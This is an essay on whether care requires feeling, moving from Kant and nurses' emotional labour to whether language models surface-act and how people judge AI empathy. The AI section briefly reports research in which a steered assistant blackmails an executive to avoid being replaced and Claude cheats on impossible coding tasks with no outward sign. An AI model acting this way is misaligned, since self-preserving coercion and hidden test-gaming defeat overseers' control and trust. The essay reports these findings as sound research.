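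Immanuel Kant is the philosopher best known for praising help without sympathy. In *Groundwork*, he imagines a friend of humanity whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for others. The man "tears himself out of this deadly insensibility" and helps people from duty alone, and Kant says his help has real moral worth only then. Kant also imagines a man who is cold by temperament but helps from duty, and says this shows a higher worth of character than a kind nature could give him.

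Kant's cold man is not a clear example of someone who cares without ever having felt anything. Kant gives him "little sympathy," which is more than none, and says that he may be cold because he is good at enduring his own sufferings, so he knows what pain is. Kant thinks that people who act from duty act out of respect for the moral law, and he counts respect as a feeling, although one that reason produces. He is also asking what makes an action morally worthy, not whether the man cares about the people he helps.

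A more recent thought experiment comes from Anna Smajdor's *Against Compassion?*, a response to politicians who wanted more compassionate nurses after the Mid Staffordshire scandal. She asks us to suppose we knew that a hospital trust had contained no compassion for some time, although every patient and relative was satisfied and the trust met every safety requirement. If we would no longer press for measures to promote compassion, she argues, then we value it at least partly for other things we associate with it, and we might do better to pursue those directly.

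This is quite a persuasive argument about hospital policy, but it can't show that care is possible without feeling, because Smajdor stipulates that the patients are satisfied and safe. Part of the dispute is whether a hospital trust without compassion could keep them that way. She does seem to think that individuals can care without feeling. Medical Xpress' *Compassion isn't the key to NHS failings according to report* (2013) quotes her as saying that good healthcare workers make sure that the presence or absence of compassion "does not interfere with their care." That is good advice for the short term, but nobody knows whether people can follow it for ten years.

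### Objections to the cases

Many of the nurses in these studies are poor examples of care without feeling, which would require a nurse who feels nothing. The nurses who told Lartey and colleagues about holding back anger, for instance, felt the anger they hid.

The best reply is that the angry nurse still shows that care doesn't need a *warm* feeling at the time, and that if a nurse can be kind while angry, she ought to be able to be kind while feeling nothing. The second claim is doubtful, because an angry nurse is at least paying attention to the patient, whereas a nurse who feels nothing may have nothing to keep her mind on him.

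Acting may also produce the feeling it imitates. Kim (2018), in *Emotional Labor in the Care Field and Empathy-enhancing Education by Reading Literature*, argues that a nurse's forced smile can become genuine, drawing on the psychologist William James's view that bodily expression comes before emotion. According to *Being kind in unkind spaces*, some researchers think that acting empathically leads to real empathy, while others worry that simulated consultations teach medical students to put on a performance.

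If Kim is right, a nurse who has smiled at her patients for six months may have repeatedly made herself a little fond of them, which would make her a bad example of long-term care without feeling. The claim about single acts still holds, because a feeling that comes after a smile can't have caused it.

Another worry is that earlier feeling built the habits that now work without it. Ruth may have noticed the untouched tea only because years of worrying about patients taught her what to look for. Followers of Patricia Benner's very influential theory of how nurses become experts hold that clinicians perceive what matters partly through emotional engagement. Gobet and Chassy criticize her theory and offer a rival based on research into how experts store and recognize patterns. Chess grandmasters, for example, can recall a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. If a nurse's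 intuition works like this, it could easily outlast the feelings she had while acquiring it.

People might even be able to learn to read chess positions, or patients, without feeling anything, although they rarely spend years doing so when the work doesn't interest them.

A defender of care without feeling can reply that how Ruth learned to care doesn't settle what her caring consists in now. A pianist who practiced as a child only to please her mother can still play without her mother in the room. This is a good reply for someone who has felt things in the past, but it doesn't help a being that never has. Moving Ruth to a children's ward would also test whether she is relying on old habits. If she learned there, while still numb, to spot the toddler who has gone too quiet, old habits couldn't explain it.

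Nurses who feel no pity may still feel guilt, pride in their work, or worry about what the next shift will find. Any of these could move a tired nurse to answer a call bell. One can reply that such feelings mostly concern the nurse herself, and that people who say care requires feeling usually mean tenderness toward the patient. A follower of Frankfurt could add that the nurse feels guilty because she has let down something she was already committed to.

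I think this reply is a good answer to whether care requires warmth, but it doesn't show that care is possible without any feeling. None of the studies describes a nurse who feels no guilt, pride or worry, so we can't tell from them whether such a nurse would get up for the bell.

Burnout scores are also an imprecise measure of lost feeling because they cover a nurse's patients in general, and she may be callous about most of them but devoted to one. The scores also group numb nurses with tired ones, which makes any harm from numbness easy to miss. Suppose 100 nurses score high on burnout but only ten are numb, and those ten make two errors a month each while the others make one. Together they make 110 errors a month, compared with 100 if numbness did no harm, and many studies would miss the difference. Asking nurses what they feel about a particular patient would be more precise, but they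 can be wrong about that too.

The remaining objection is that steady conduct may be only obedience. Nurses answer to managers and professional codes and need their pay, so a nurse who didn't care at all might still turn her patients on time to keep her job. Saying that most nurses do care doesn't answer the objection, because the question is how anyone could tell. But following a code isn't always mere obedience, since a nurse who would keep to it even if the hospital dropped it is committed to something. To tell obedience from commitment, we need to know what she does when the two would lead to different actions.

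### Telling commitment from compliance

Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. He does it because honest dealing is good for business. *From duty for the right reasons* (2018) presents a view on which a right action deserves moral credit when the person's motive makes it no accident that she did the right thing. The merchant treats his customers fairly, but his motive doesn't meet this condition, because it leads him to be fair only as long as fairness is profitable.

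Now imagine two nurses, Marie and Joyce, who work on the same ward and have identical records. Their patients get no pressure ulcers, their charts are complete, and nobody has complained about either of them. Both say that they feel nothing for their patients. Marie is committed to them, and Joyce does what the job requires. Their conduct differs in situations like these:

| Situation | Marie | Joyce |
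|---|---|---|
| **Nobody is watching.** At four in the morning, a woman with dementia has dry, cracked lips. | Moistens them | Walks past, though she would stop if a relative were there |
| **The reward disappears.** The hospital stops auditing how much patients drink. | Goes on helping them drink | Puts the cup on the table and leaves |
| **Helping costs her something.** A frightened man asks her to stay as her shift ends. | Stays, and misses her bus | Tells him that the next nurse will be along soon |
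| **No rule foresaw the need.** A man keeps trying to get up and go home. | Finds out that his dog is alone there, and phones a neighbor | Follows the procedure for restless patients |
| **She makes a mistake.** She gives the wrong dose, and nobody notices. | Checks on the patient and tells the doctor | Sees that the patient looks fine, and says nothing |

Most of this, including the dry lips and the lonely dogs, would never appear in their records. Marie's mistake might appear, and she would then look like the worse nurse because hers is the only error anyone reports.

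Each test can give the wrong result. A nurse who expects God to reward her work, as one of the Ghanaian nurses did, never thinks of herself as unobserved. Someone who stays late may be unable to say no. Failing a test can also reveal very little about whether a nurse cares. A committed nurse with a child to collect from school can't miss her bus, and one who has worked three double shifts may walk past the dry lips because she hasn't seen them.

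The test of an unforeseen need is probably the most telling, because Joyce can't obey an instruction that nobody has given. It isn't perfect either, since a clever nurse may simply enjoy working out why the man is restless, and a rule like "treat the whole person" covers almost any need. But Halpern would also expect a numb nurse to fail this test. If Marie really is numb and regularly finds out about people's dogs, she is a problem for Halpern's view as well as an example of commitment.

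What a nurse does first after a mistake can help show whom she is concerned about. A nurse who takes the patient's blood pressure is thinking about the patient, while one who first works out what to tell the manager may feel terrible, but mostly for herself. The order isn't conclusive, because a beginner who cares about the patient could be frightened and do the right things in the wrong order.

The tests are more convincing together than alone. A selfish motive could explain Marie's conduct in each case, such as hope of heaven for the dry lips, a love of puzzles for the dog and fear of discovery for the wrong dose. But nearly every case needs a new selfish motive, whereas a commitment to the patients explains them all. People use the same reasoning to decide whether a friend is a real one, and it is about as likely to be wrong here.

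Some of the tests would be fairly easy to run in hospitals. When a hospital drops an audit, researchers could check whether nurses keep doing the work it counted. They could also ask relatives about small things nurses do that nobody charts. Secretly watching nurses at four in the morning would raise ethical problems, and telling them about it would defeat the test, which depends on nurses believing they are unobserved.

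However, these tests can distinguish commitment from compliance but not feeling from numbness. Marie might pass all five because she is fonder of her patients than she realizes. Anyone who cites her as proof that care doesn't require feeling needs separate evidence that she is numb, and that evidence is mostly her own word.

### Whether effort is evidence of commitment

Surface acting is hard work, and one might think the effort alone shows commitment, because a nurse wouldn't wear herself out being pleasant to people who don't matter to her.

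A nurse may work hard at smiling for the money, since a pleasant manner counts at her appraisal. Her effort shows that she wants something enough to work for it, but not what she wants. It starts to be evidence of commitment to the patient when she would lose nothing by stopping. When a tired nurse manages a smile for a confused old man who won't remember it, and nobody else is in the room, that is stronger evidence of commitment than a smile for the ward manager's mother.

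Effort is also a confusing guide to how much credit a person deserves. In *Effort and Moral Worth*, Sorensen (2010) tries to explain why people who do good effortlessly and people who have to struggle both seem to deserve high praise. Kant's grieving man has to struggle, and Kant gives him more credit than the man who enjoys helping. Stohr observes in *Virtue Ethics and Kant's Cold-Hearted Benefactor* that few passages in moral philosophy have attracted as much scorn as this one. Most people would rather be helped by the cheerful man, and many would also think him the better man.

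Both reactions make sense if effort matters mainly as evidence of commitment. A nurse who struggles to be kind and succeeds shows that her commitment is strong enough to overcome the difficulty. A nurse who finds kindness easy may be just as committed, but her commitment is untested until kindness gets difficult.

It also matters why a nurse has to struggle to be gentle. If she has been on her feet for fourteen hours, the effort reflects only well on her. If she despises fat patients or drug users, we can admire her self-control and still wish she needed less of it.

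A nurse who uses up her strength on looking sympathetic while a patient waits for his morphine has her priorities wrong, because that effort helps nobody. *The influence of personal and environmental factors on professionalism in medical education* notes that energy for emotional labor is finite. A committed nurse near the end of her strength might therefore stop smiling and keep the rest of her energy for the work. Her patients would see a grim face, and anyone who took surface acting as the sign of commitment would wrongly conclude that she lacked it.

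### Larson and Yao's case for acting

If warmth without feeling can serve a commitment, perhaps clinicians should learn to produce it on purpose. Eric Larson, a physician, and Xin Yao, then a doctoral student at a business school, argued for something close to this in *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship* (2005). They think all health professionals should show empathy, even when it is hard, and doctors should practice it the way actors do. They consider deep acting the better method, but a doctor may fall back on surface acting when she can't immediately understand the patient. The University of Washington's *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005) gives the example of a patient whose values are entirely different from the doctor's.

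*Clinical empathy as emotional labor in medical work* (2020) reports that American patients increasingly want emotionally warm interactions with their doctors. Larson and Yao say that doctors heal people more effectively, and enjoy their work more, when they engage in empathy. But their article is a proposal based partly on research on service workers, and they didn't test it on patients.

Their definitions don't cover Ruth, the nurse who matters most here. In deep acting, as they describe it, a doctor generates both emotional and cognitive reactions that fit with empathy. In surface acting, she behaves empathically without either reaction. Ruth has only the cognitive one. She understands quite well that a patient is frightened and what would calm him, but she doesn't feel anything about it. If deep acting does make doctors better healers, the reason could be that they have understood their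 patients, in which case Ruth can do as much for hers.

Larson gives an example of how little a caring manner can prove. In HealthDay's *And the Oscar Goes to . . . Doc Brown?*, he recalls the most popular obstetrician in his hometown, who sat down and lit a cigarette whenever he met with a patient. His patients loved him and believed he had spent a lot of time with them, though he hadn't. Larson says the man's manner "communicated caring," but he wants doctors to learn something deeper. We can't tell from that manner whether the obstetrician was devoted to his patients or just wanted a cigarette.

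Is a nurse who acts warm deceiving her patients? Louise de Raeve (2002), in *The Modification of Emotional Responses*, concludes that emotional labor doesn't make nurse-patient relationships inherently untrustworthy. She suggests that authenticity in nursing may need different criteria from authenticity among friends. She also rejects deep acting as a model for nurses, so she doesn't think they become trustworthy by working up the right feeling.

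Hardman (2023), in *Pretending to care*, argues that some clinical care involves pretence without being deceptive, because it doesn't depend on getting the patient to believe anything. Much of a nurse's cheerfulness could be like this, since a patient who gets a bright "Good morning!" at six o'clock doesn't usually conclude that the nurse is delighted to see him.

He may reasonably conclude that she will look after him. Neither Marie nor Joyce feels anything, but if that is what the smile conveys, Marie's is sincere and Joyce's is at best half sincere, because Joyce will look after him only while somebody is checking.

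Commitment can't make every display honest, though. Suppose Marie tells a widower that she cried when she heard about his wife, but she didn't. Her devotion to his welfare doesn't make what she said true. She could have told him instead that she was on duty all night and that he should ring if he couldn't sleep.

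## Whether AI systems can be said to surface-act

Marie told the widower, falsely, that she had cried for his wife. A chatbot might write to the same man that it is deeply sorry for his loss, which can look like surface acting too. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train them further to reply as an assistant, usually a friendly one.

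A nurse who surface-acts follows a rule about what to show, feels something different, and makes an effort to hide that feeling. A language model might meet all, some or none of these conditions.

### The rule, the feeling and the work

The rule is the easiest to find. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like characteristics. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains that character to be helpful and honest, among other things. If developers reward patient replies and penalize rude ones, the replies will follow a rule much as a flight attendant's smile does.

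A flight attendant knows the display rule, may resent it, and can break it on a bad day. Training a model to be cheerful changes the model itself, so it is more like hiring someone cheerful than telling someone gloomy to smile. A business that instructs a chatbot to stay upbeat with customers comes closer to imposing a display rule, since the same model might have replied differently without the instruction.

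The work involved in surface acting is much harder to identify in a language model. A nurse needs some effort to hold back a scowl, but a standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word, whether the word is kind or rude, and doesn't tire. Part of that computation could still go into suppressing a reply the model would otherwise have given. Whether that counts as work depends on whether work must take extra effort or cause fatigue.

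That leaves the feeling, for which there are three possibilities.

| Inside the model | Human comparison | Does it resemble surface acting? |
|---|---|---|
| No inner state at all | A recorded announcement thanking passengers for their patience | No, there is nothing for the display to differ from |
| States that match the warm reply | A nurse who is fond of her patient, or has made herself fond of him | No, it is closer to genuine expression or deep acting |
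| States that differ from the warm reply | An angry nurse who speaks gently | Yes, if keeping them apart takes work |

Ruth surface-acts when she speaks kindly to patients she feels nothing for, because she is covering up her own flatness, which she may be ashamed of. Her case is not a counterexample, since the recorded announcement has no such state to cover up.

"Inner state" can mean something the model feels, or only something inside it that affects its replies as an emotion would. Researchers have started to look for the second kind.

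### Asking the models

Researchers have given language models something like the questionnaires that nurses fill in. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, built 500 short scenarios in which someone feels an emotion in front of another person. Each has three possible endings. In one scenario, a worker faces bullies while a newer coworker watches. He can give a short laugh while his hands shake, which is surface acting. He can remind himself that the bullies are really talking about their own problems, and answer evenly. Or he can step back and tell them to stop, his voice breaking.

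Five models chose endings while playing 50 fictional characters. The researchers described each character's personality in two ways, from ratings by the public and from the model's own answers in character. Deep acting was the most common choice in eight of the ten combinations of model and method. With no character to play, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose deep acting 68% of the time, genuine expression 22% and surface acting 10%. Nurses seem quite different, at least in the Chinese survey, where most relied mainly on surface acting.

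These choices are weak evidence of how a model produces its own warmth. GPT-5.4 also wrote the endings, and its instructions required every surface-acting ending to include a visible sign of the real feeling, like the shaking hands. Surface acting therefore usually meant failing to hide one's distress, and the models may just have chosen the most composed ending. Saim and Jiang suspect that models avoid surface acting because it sounds socially undesirable in ordinary language.

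The choices also depend heavily on the role. When GPT-5.4 was given only a character's name and the film or show he came from, deep acting fell to 36.6% and surface acting rose to 29.5%. More conscientious characters chose genuine expression less often, whereas studies of human workers have found the opposite.

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave 11 older models tests that psychologists use on people. On a questionnaire about affective empathy, which means sharing another person's feelings, GPT-4o scored 14 and several models scored zero, while psychology undergraduates averaged about 44.5. But a model trained to deny having feelings will score low whatever is going on inside it, and one trained to claim feelings would presumably score high.

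The models did much better at cognitive empathy, which the researchers could test with questions that have right answers. On a test of what someone would feel in a given situation, GPT-4o got 80% right and psychology students in Sydney got 71%. Three models had perfect scores on stories about misunderstandings, white lies and double bluffs. Williams and Rosman report that these models outperformed humans on the stories too, but the humans were children, and the best group was British eight-year-olds.

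Models are worse at recognizing feelings that people hide. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), GPT-5 scored 66.94 on apparent emotions and 57.60 on hidden ones when tested in Chinese. Claude's score fell further, from 66.95 to 48.16. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior felt aggrieved, but the correct answer was dissatisfaction. Halpern worries about detached clinicians making this kind of mistake, since a patient who resents his treatment may only ask a polite question about it.

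Williams and Rosman see an advantage in a model having high cognitive and low affective empathy, because it could give steady support without emotional fatigue. Such a model would be rather like Ruth, who understands her patients without feeling for them. But the comparison assumes that a questionnaire can show what a model feels.

### Looking inside

Other researchers examine what happens inside a model while it reads and writes. A model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. A pattern in these numbers can represent a concept, such as anger, and researchers can check when the pattern appears.

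Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to identify which of ten emotions a short description was about. It was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words in the description was right 54.6% of the time, so most of what the first one found was available in the wording.

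Bollepally and colleagues then had the model answer 200 emotional messages in the role of a medical assistant. While writing its replies, the model gave emotional words in the messages 1.89 times as much attention per word as other words. "Attention" here is a technical term for how strongly the model draws on each earlier word. The researchers acknowledge that this result doesn't prove the emotional words shaped the replies.

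The user's emotion was weaker in the replies than in the user's messages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the pattern for that emotion and 0 is no relation, messages averaged 0.239 and replies 0.125. The match weakened in 77% of cases. It weakened most for furious and angry users, but grew stronger for grateful ones.

The study measures how closely a reply mirrors the user's emotion, which is different from whether the reply is sympathetic. A good nurse doesn't answer a furious patient furiously, so her words would also show less anger than his. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model stopped responding to angry users, and it doesn't show whether the model has any emotion of its own.

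The most detailed study is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. To get a pattern for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector, they averaged the model's internal activations over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions.

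The patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user writes that he feels great after taking Tylenol and wants more. The "terrified" pattern is stronger when he has taken a dangerous 8,000 mg than when he has taken 1,000 mg, although he sounds equally happy.

The "loving" pattern, the most relevant one to warmth, rose just before the model's reply in all eight conversations designed to separate the user's mood from the assistant's, including one where the user complained that the last answer had been useless. Across the emotions tested, the patterns at that point predicted the tone of the reply better than those at the end of the user's message (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59). So when Claude writes warmly, an internal representation of warmth is usually active too. This fits the second possibility in the table better than the third.

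The patterns also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it pairs of activities from a list of 64 and asked which it preferred. Comforting someone who is struggling ranked sixth, far above formatting data into tables. When they strengthened the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity, it preferred that activity more.

But strengthening the "loving" pattern didn't make the model look after people better. One user was afraid to paint disasters because their paintings seemed to predict the future. The unaltered model politely explained coincidence and suggested a test. With the "loving" pattern strengthened, the model called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint with intention.

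Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after its training as an assistant, using a message from someone who had stopped talking to most people and relied on the AI instead. The "loving" and "empathetic" patterns were highly active both times. After training, the "gloomy" and "weary" patterns were stronger, and the reply expressed concern more bluntly. The words and the internal patterns had changed together, which counts against the suspicion that training only adds a friendly manner to a model that is quite different underneath. But the researchers could only detect changes in the patterns they already knew how to look for.

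This is a little like deep acting, except that a nurse who deep-acts works on her own feelings, while in Claude's case the company did the work.

### Calm replies to insults

Only the third possibility, a hidden state that differs from the display, resembles surface acting. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for it using invented dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and shows another. In one, a man with mounting medical bills has just missed a promotion for the third time. He is desperate, but he calmly tells a coworker that the colleague who got the job will do well. The researchers made 100 dialogues for each of 210 combinations of emotions and extracted patterns for the hidden emotions.

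They then insulted the model, calling it useless or its work garbage, and it replied calmly. The pattern for hidden anger became active as it did so, but the ordinary anger pattern did not. When they described an injustice instead, such as a neighbor beating his children, the model expressed its negative response openly, and the hidden-anger pattern stayed inactive.

Sofroniew and colleagues think the pattern represents the *deflection* of anger, meaning that anger would make sense in the situation but the speaker isn't expressing it. This resembles a nurse smiling at a rude patient, but representing anger may not require feeling it. A novelist writing about a butler who stays polite to an insulting guest has to keep the butler's anger in mind, but she needn't be angry herself.

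They have some good evidence for this. The hidden-anger pattern has very little in common with the ordinary anger pattern. When they strengthened the hidden-fear pattern in a story about a man whose creditor has threatened to kill him, the man said he wasn't afraid of anything. They also ran a test in which an AI assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72% in one version, whereas strengthening patterns for hidden emotions, including anger, had little or no effect. If the hidden-anger pattern were suppressed rage, one would expect a larger effect. The interpretation isn't complete, because the hidden-emotion patterns also respond to some strongly positive messages, and nobody has explained why.

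A clearer case of an internal state that doesn't show comes from tests in which researchers gave Claude programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers went from weakening the "desperate" pattern to strengthening it. Yet in an example where the strengthened pattern led the model to cheat, its writing showed no sign of desperation.

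That is a gap between the model's internal state and what it displays, but the researchers had put the desperation there, and nothing suggests that the model was working to hide it. A nurse who makes mistakes because she is coming down with flu isn't surface-acting, even if nobody can tell that she is ill.

Something closer to surface acting could arise through training. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that if developers penalize a model for expressing negative emotions, it may learn to conceal them while the internal patterns remain. The model would then have a display rule and a hidden state that conflicts with that rule.

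### Why this doesn't show that anything is felt

None of these studies shows whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and say they don't address subjective experience. The model uses the same patterns for the assistant, the user and characters in fiction. If the "sad" pattern is active while Claude writes about a grieving widow in a novel, hardly anyone would conclude that Claude is grieving. It's hard to say why the same pattern should count as grief when Claude writes as the assistant.

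The patterns are also mostly momentary. A nurse can stay angry from one patient to the next, but the emotion patterns in Claude track whatever is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier, which identified a character's hidden emotion 76% of the time in invented dialogues, compared with about 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues.

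This doesn't rule out a lasting state. The model can draw on earlier parts of a conversation at any point, so it may not have to maintain an emotion over time as a person does. Sofroniew and colleagues think persistence may be the wrong test for such a system.

The model's descriptions of itself don't settle the question either. When the researchers strengthened the "loving" pattern and asked Claude how it felt, it mentioned warmth in the conversation. When they strengthened the "angry" pattern, it said it seemed to be functioning properly and was ready to help. These were single answers, but they suggest that a model's self-report can leave out a pattern that is strongly active inside it.

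People who accept all these results can still disagree about whether a model feels anything, because they disagree about what an emotion is. If an emotion is whatever plays a certain role in guiding behavior, Claude may already have something like emotions. Others think emotions result from states of the body, and Claude has no heartbeat or hormones. Stanford's Luo Lab, commenting on the Anthropic study, considers it debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in brains by studying those in a language model. It would be just as risky to infer what a model feels from what we know about brains.

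### Care in the movement

Some philosophers think that a machine could take part in care whatever the answer. In *Care is in the Air*, Meacham and Studley replace the question of whether medical robots can care with the question of whether they can help create an "environment of care". They think a robot can do this by moving in the right ways. It has to notice signs that someone is vulnerable, respond appropriately, and give that person a reasonable expectation that it will keep doing so.

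One might call this an expressivist account of robot care, because it locates care in what the robot expresses rather than in an inner state. It differs from Bubeck's or Engster's practice account, which focuses on meeting needs, because a hoist that lifts a patient out of bed meets a need without expressing anything. Meacham and Studley would want a robot to slow down when the patient winces.

Meacham and Studley start from the fact that we can't observe each other's inner states. Patients and nurses create caring environments anyway, and so do people and animals that can't reflect on their own states. Meacham and Studley conclude that we have no reason to rule out robots that behave in the right way. They add that meaning arises between people instead of inside them. They quote the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who describes being shouted at by an angry man and says that the anger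 is in the room, in the space between the two of them.

The first step is weaker than it looks. A patient can't see whether a pill contains a drug or only sugar, but the difference still matters. The example of animals doesn't help much either, because a dog that lies down beside its sick owner presumably has feelings, even if it can't reflect on them.

Meacham and Studley answer three objections to their view:

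- **Care looks to the future.** Someone who cares about a patient is concerned about how he will be next week, and a robot may have no sense of next week. They reply that the concern only has to show in behavior, and that a robot can be predictable enough for the patient to count on its attention.
- **Care involves responsibility.** Being responsible seems to require that others can sanction you if you fail, and a robot with no concern for its own existence may have nothing to fear from a sanction. They find this the most serious objection. Their easier reply is to drop responsibility from the requirements, because a reasonable expectation that the care will continue does the same ethical work.
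- **The robot deceives the patient.** They reply that the relationship and the patient's emotions are real, even though the robot isn't aware of them, and that human carers pretend too.

The reply about responsibility is a large concession. A patient can rely on an elevator, but he can't blame it if it fails. If a nurse forgets his painkillers, she owes him an explanation. If a robot forgets them, the hospital or the manufacturer would have to explain instead. That may be enough to protect patients, but the responsibility then belongs to people outside the caring relationship. Tronto's account of care, which includes responsibility among its four moral qualities, would then fit the whole hospital better than the robot.

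Meacham and Studley wrote about robots with bodies, while a chatbot has only words. Still, they count any difference that changes the meaning of a situation as expressive, so a well-timed question on a screen could probably qualify. A chatbot can notice that someone sounds frightened and ask about it. It would have more trouble with the expectation of continued attention if it couldn't remember the conversation the next day.

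They also mention brain studies in which people's emotional responses to robots were similar to their responses to people but weaker, and in which areas thought to help us infer other people's mental states didn't respond to artificial partners. A later version of the argument, *Could a Robot Care?* (2017), also reports a difference in intensity. They think this could change as people get used to robots. For now, the difference is awkward for their view, because if care depends only on the movements, it shouldn't matter much to patients what makes them.

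### Whether robot care deceives

Robert and Linda Sparrow made the best-known case against such care in a 2006 article on robots in aged care. In a passage that Meacham and Studley quote, the Sparrows accept that a robot can make someone feel cared for, but they think it usually does so because the person mistakenly believes that the robot has properties it lacks, such as being kind or pleased to see them. They write of "delusions that cause people to feel loved or cared for by robots."

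Telling people that they are dealing with a machine wouldn't fully answer this, because Sparrow and Sparrow include unconscious reactions among the mistakes. A lonely man may know that a robot isn't pleased to see him and still feel welcomed when it turns its head. Meacham and Studley see nothing wrong with that. People get attached to many things that they know can't feel for them, and the attachment is a real experience. Their reply works best for someone who wouldn't mind having the robot explained to him. If he would be crushed to learn that nobody had been pleased to see him, his comfort depended on a mistake.

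Meacham and Studley also point out that nurses control their own emotions at work and use a soothing voice to calm a frightened child so that they can get on with a procedure. If that is acceptable, it seems unfair to object when a robot does the same.

The two cases are less alike than this suggests. A patient who believes a nurse's forced smile may be wrong about her mood that morning, but he is right that she knows what pain is like and could have been fond of him. A patient who assumes the same things about a robot may be wrong about all of them. Sparrow and Sparrow can therefore object to the robot without condemning every nurse who smiles when she is tired. However, their objection assumes that the machine feels nothing. That was easy to assume about the robots of 2006 and is harder to be sure of now, though the Anthropic study gives no positive reason to think it is false.

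When a nurse is angry at a patient's insult but answers gently, her gentleness can be evidence of commitment, partly because holding in the anger takes effort. When Claude replies calmly to an insult, it may have a representation of anger that it doesn't express, but no one has shown that it is angry or that staying calm is hard for it.

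## How AI warmth is received and whether it goes with good conduct

Someone who gets a kind message from a chatbot can't see the patterns inside the model. He sees the words and usually knows that a program wrote them. Psychologists have tested how much the words and that knowledge each matter to people. Computer scientists have begun to test whether a model that sounds warmer also treats people better, which is harder to check.

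### Rating the words

In an early study, *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a complicated situation they were dealing with and got a reply from either a person or an AI. The AI replies made them feel more heard than the human replies did, but a reply had less effect when it was labeled as written by an AI.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared AI with stronger human competitors. They wrote ten short accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4, five members of the public and five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Graduate students and research assistants had picked the five members of the public as the most compassionate of ten. In four experiments, 556 other people rated the replies for compassion on a scale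 from 1 to 5.

| Human writers | AI's lead when raters didn't know the source | AI's lead when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public (first experiment) | 0.58 | not tested |
| Members of the public (second experiment) | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Crisis-line volunteers (third experiment) | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Crisis-line volunteers (fourth experiment) | not tested | 0.50 |

The standardized effect in the first experiment was 0.73, which means that about 77 of 100 raters gave the AI the higher average if the differences follow a bell curve. The AI's lead was largest for replies to bad experiences. In the fourth experiment, raters knew that an AI had written the replies but still scored it higher for understanding, validating and caring, with the biggest advantage in caring.

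The scores measured what each reply expressed. The crisis-line volunteers were also less used to writing replies, because they had trained to talk to callers on the phone. Their written replies scored no higher than those of the selected members of the public.

The gap looks large in health care too. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other staff answering real patients' questions. The chatbots scored higher on empathy in 13 studies, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. Pooling 13 of the 15 studies gave a standardized difference of 0.87, which means about 81 of 100 chatbot replies would score above a typical clinician's reply.

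However, the raters were mostly clinicians, students or patients standing in for the people who had asked the questions. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, often a single question. The other used a validated questionnaire scored from 10 to 50, on which ChatGPT beat neurologists by only 1.38 points. Four studies took their questions from Reddit. In one of these, raters judged 45.1% of chatbot replies empathic, compared with 4.6% of doctors' replies, but doctors who answer strangers for free may not take much time to express sympathy.

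Length probably explains some of the advantage, since a chatbot can write a long reply much faster than a doctor can. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer replies tend to get higher ratings for compassion. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than those of a plastic surgery team, but the scores for its brief replies did not differ significantly from the team's.

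### What the label changes

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how people's beliefs about who wrote a reply affect their response to it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional experience and received a reply labeled as coming from a person or an AI, though AI wrote every reply. Those who thought a person wrote it found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. They rated it lower if they suspected that the person had used AI.

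Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies as a class project at Stanford, with a different model and 272 participants. The effect was 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original. An effect of 0.34 means that about 63 of 100 people who thought a human wrote the reply would rate it above the typical rating from people who thought an AI wrote it. The penalty is real but moderate, and many people still give high ratings to replies labeled as AI.

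The penalty also depends on what the reply emphasizes. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference to ratings of replies that mainly showed understanding, but it lowered ratings of those that emphasized sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. Zhao found a similar pattern.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people also rated medical advice as less empathic (an effect of 0.27) and less reliable if they thought it came from an AI. Advice labeled "human + AI" was rated no better than advice labeled as coming from AI alone. A doctor who tells her patients that a chatbot drafts her messages may therefore get little credit for having read the drafts.

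Outside the laboratory, people usually choose whom to talk to. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) offered participants two decks of cards, one marked "HUMAN" and the other "AI." Participants imagined a situation, such as going to tell their father how much they care about him and finding that he has died in his sleep. Then they chose a deck and read a reply from that source. In the first three studies, 543 people chose the human deck 57% to 62% of the time.

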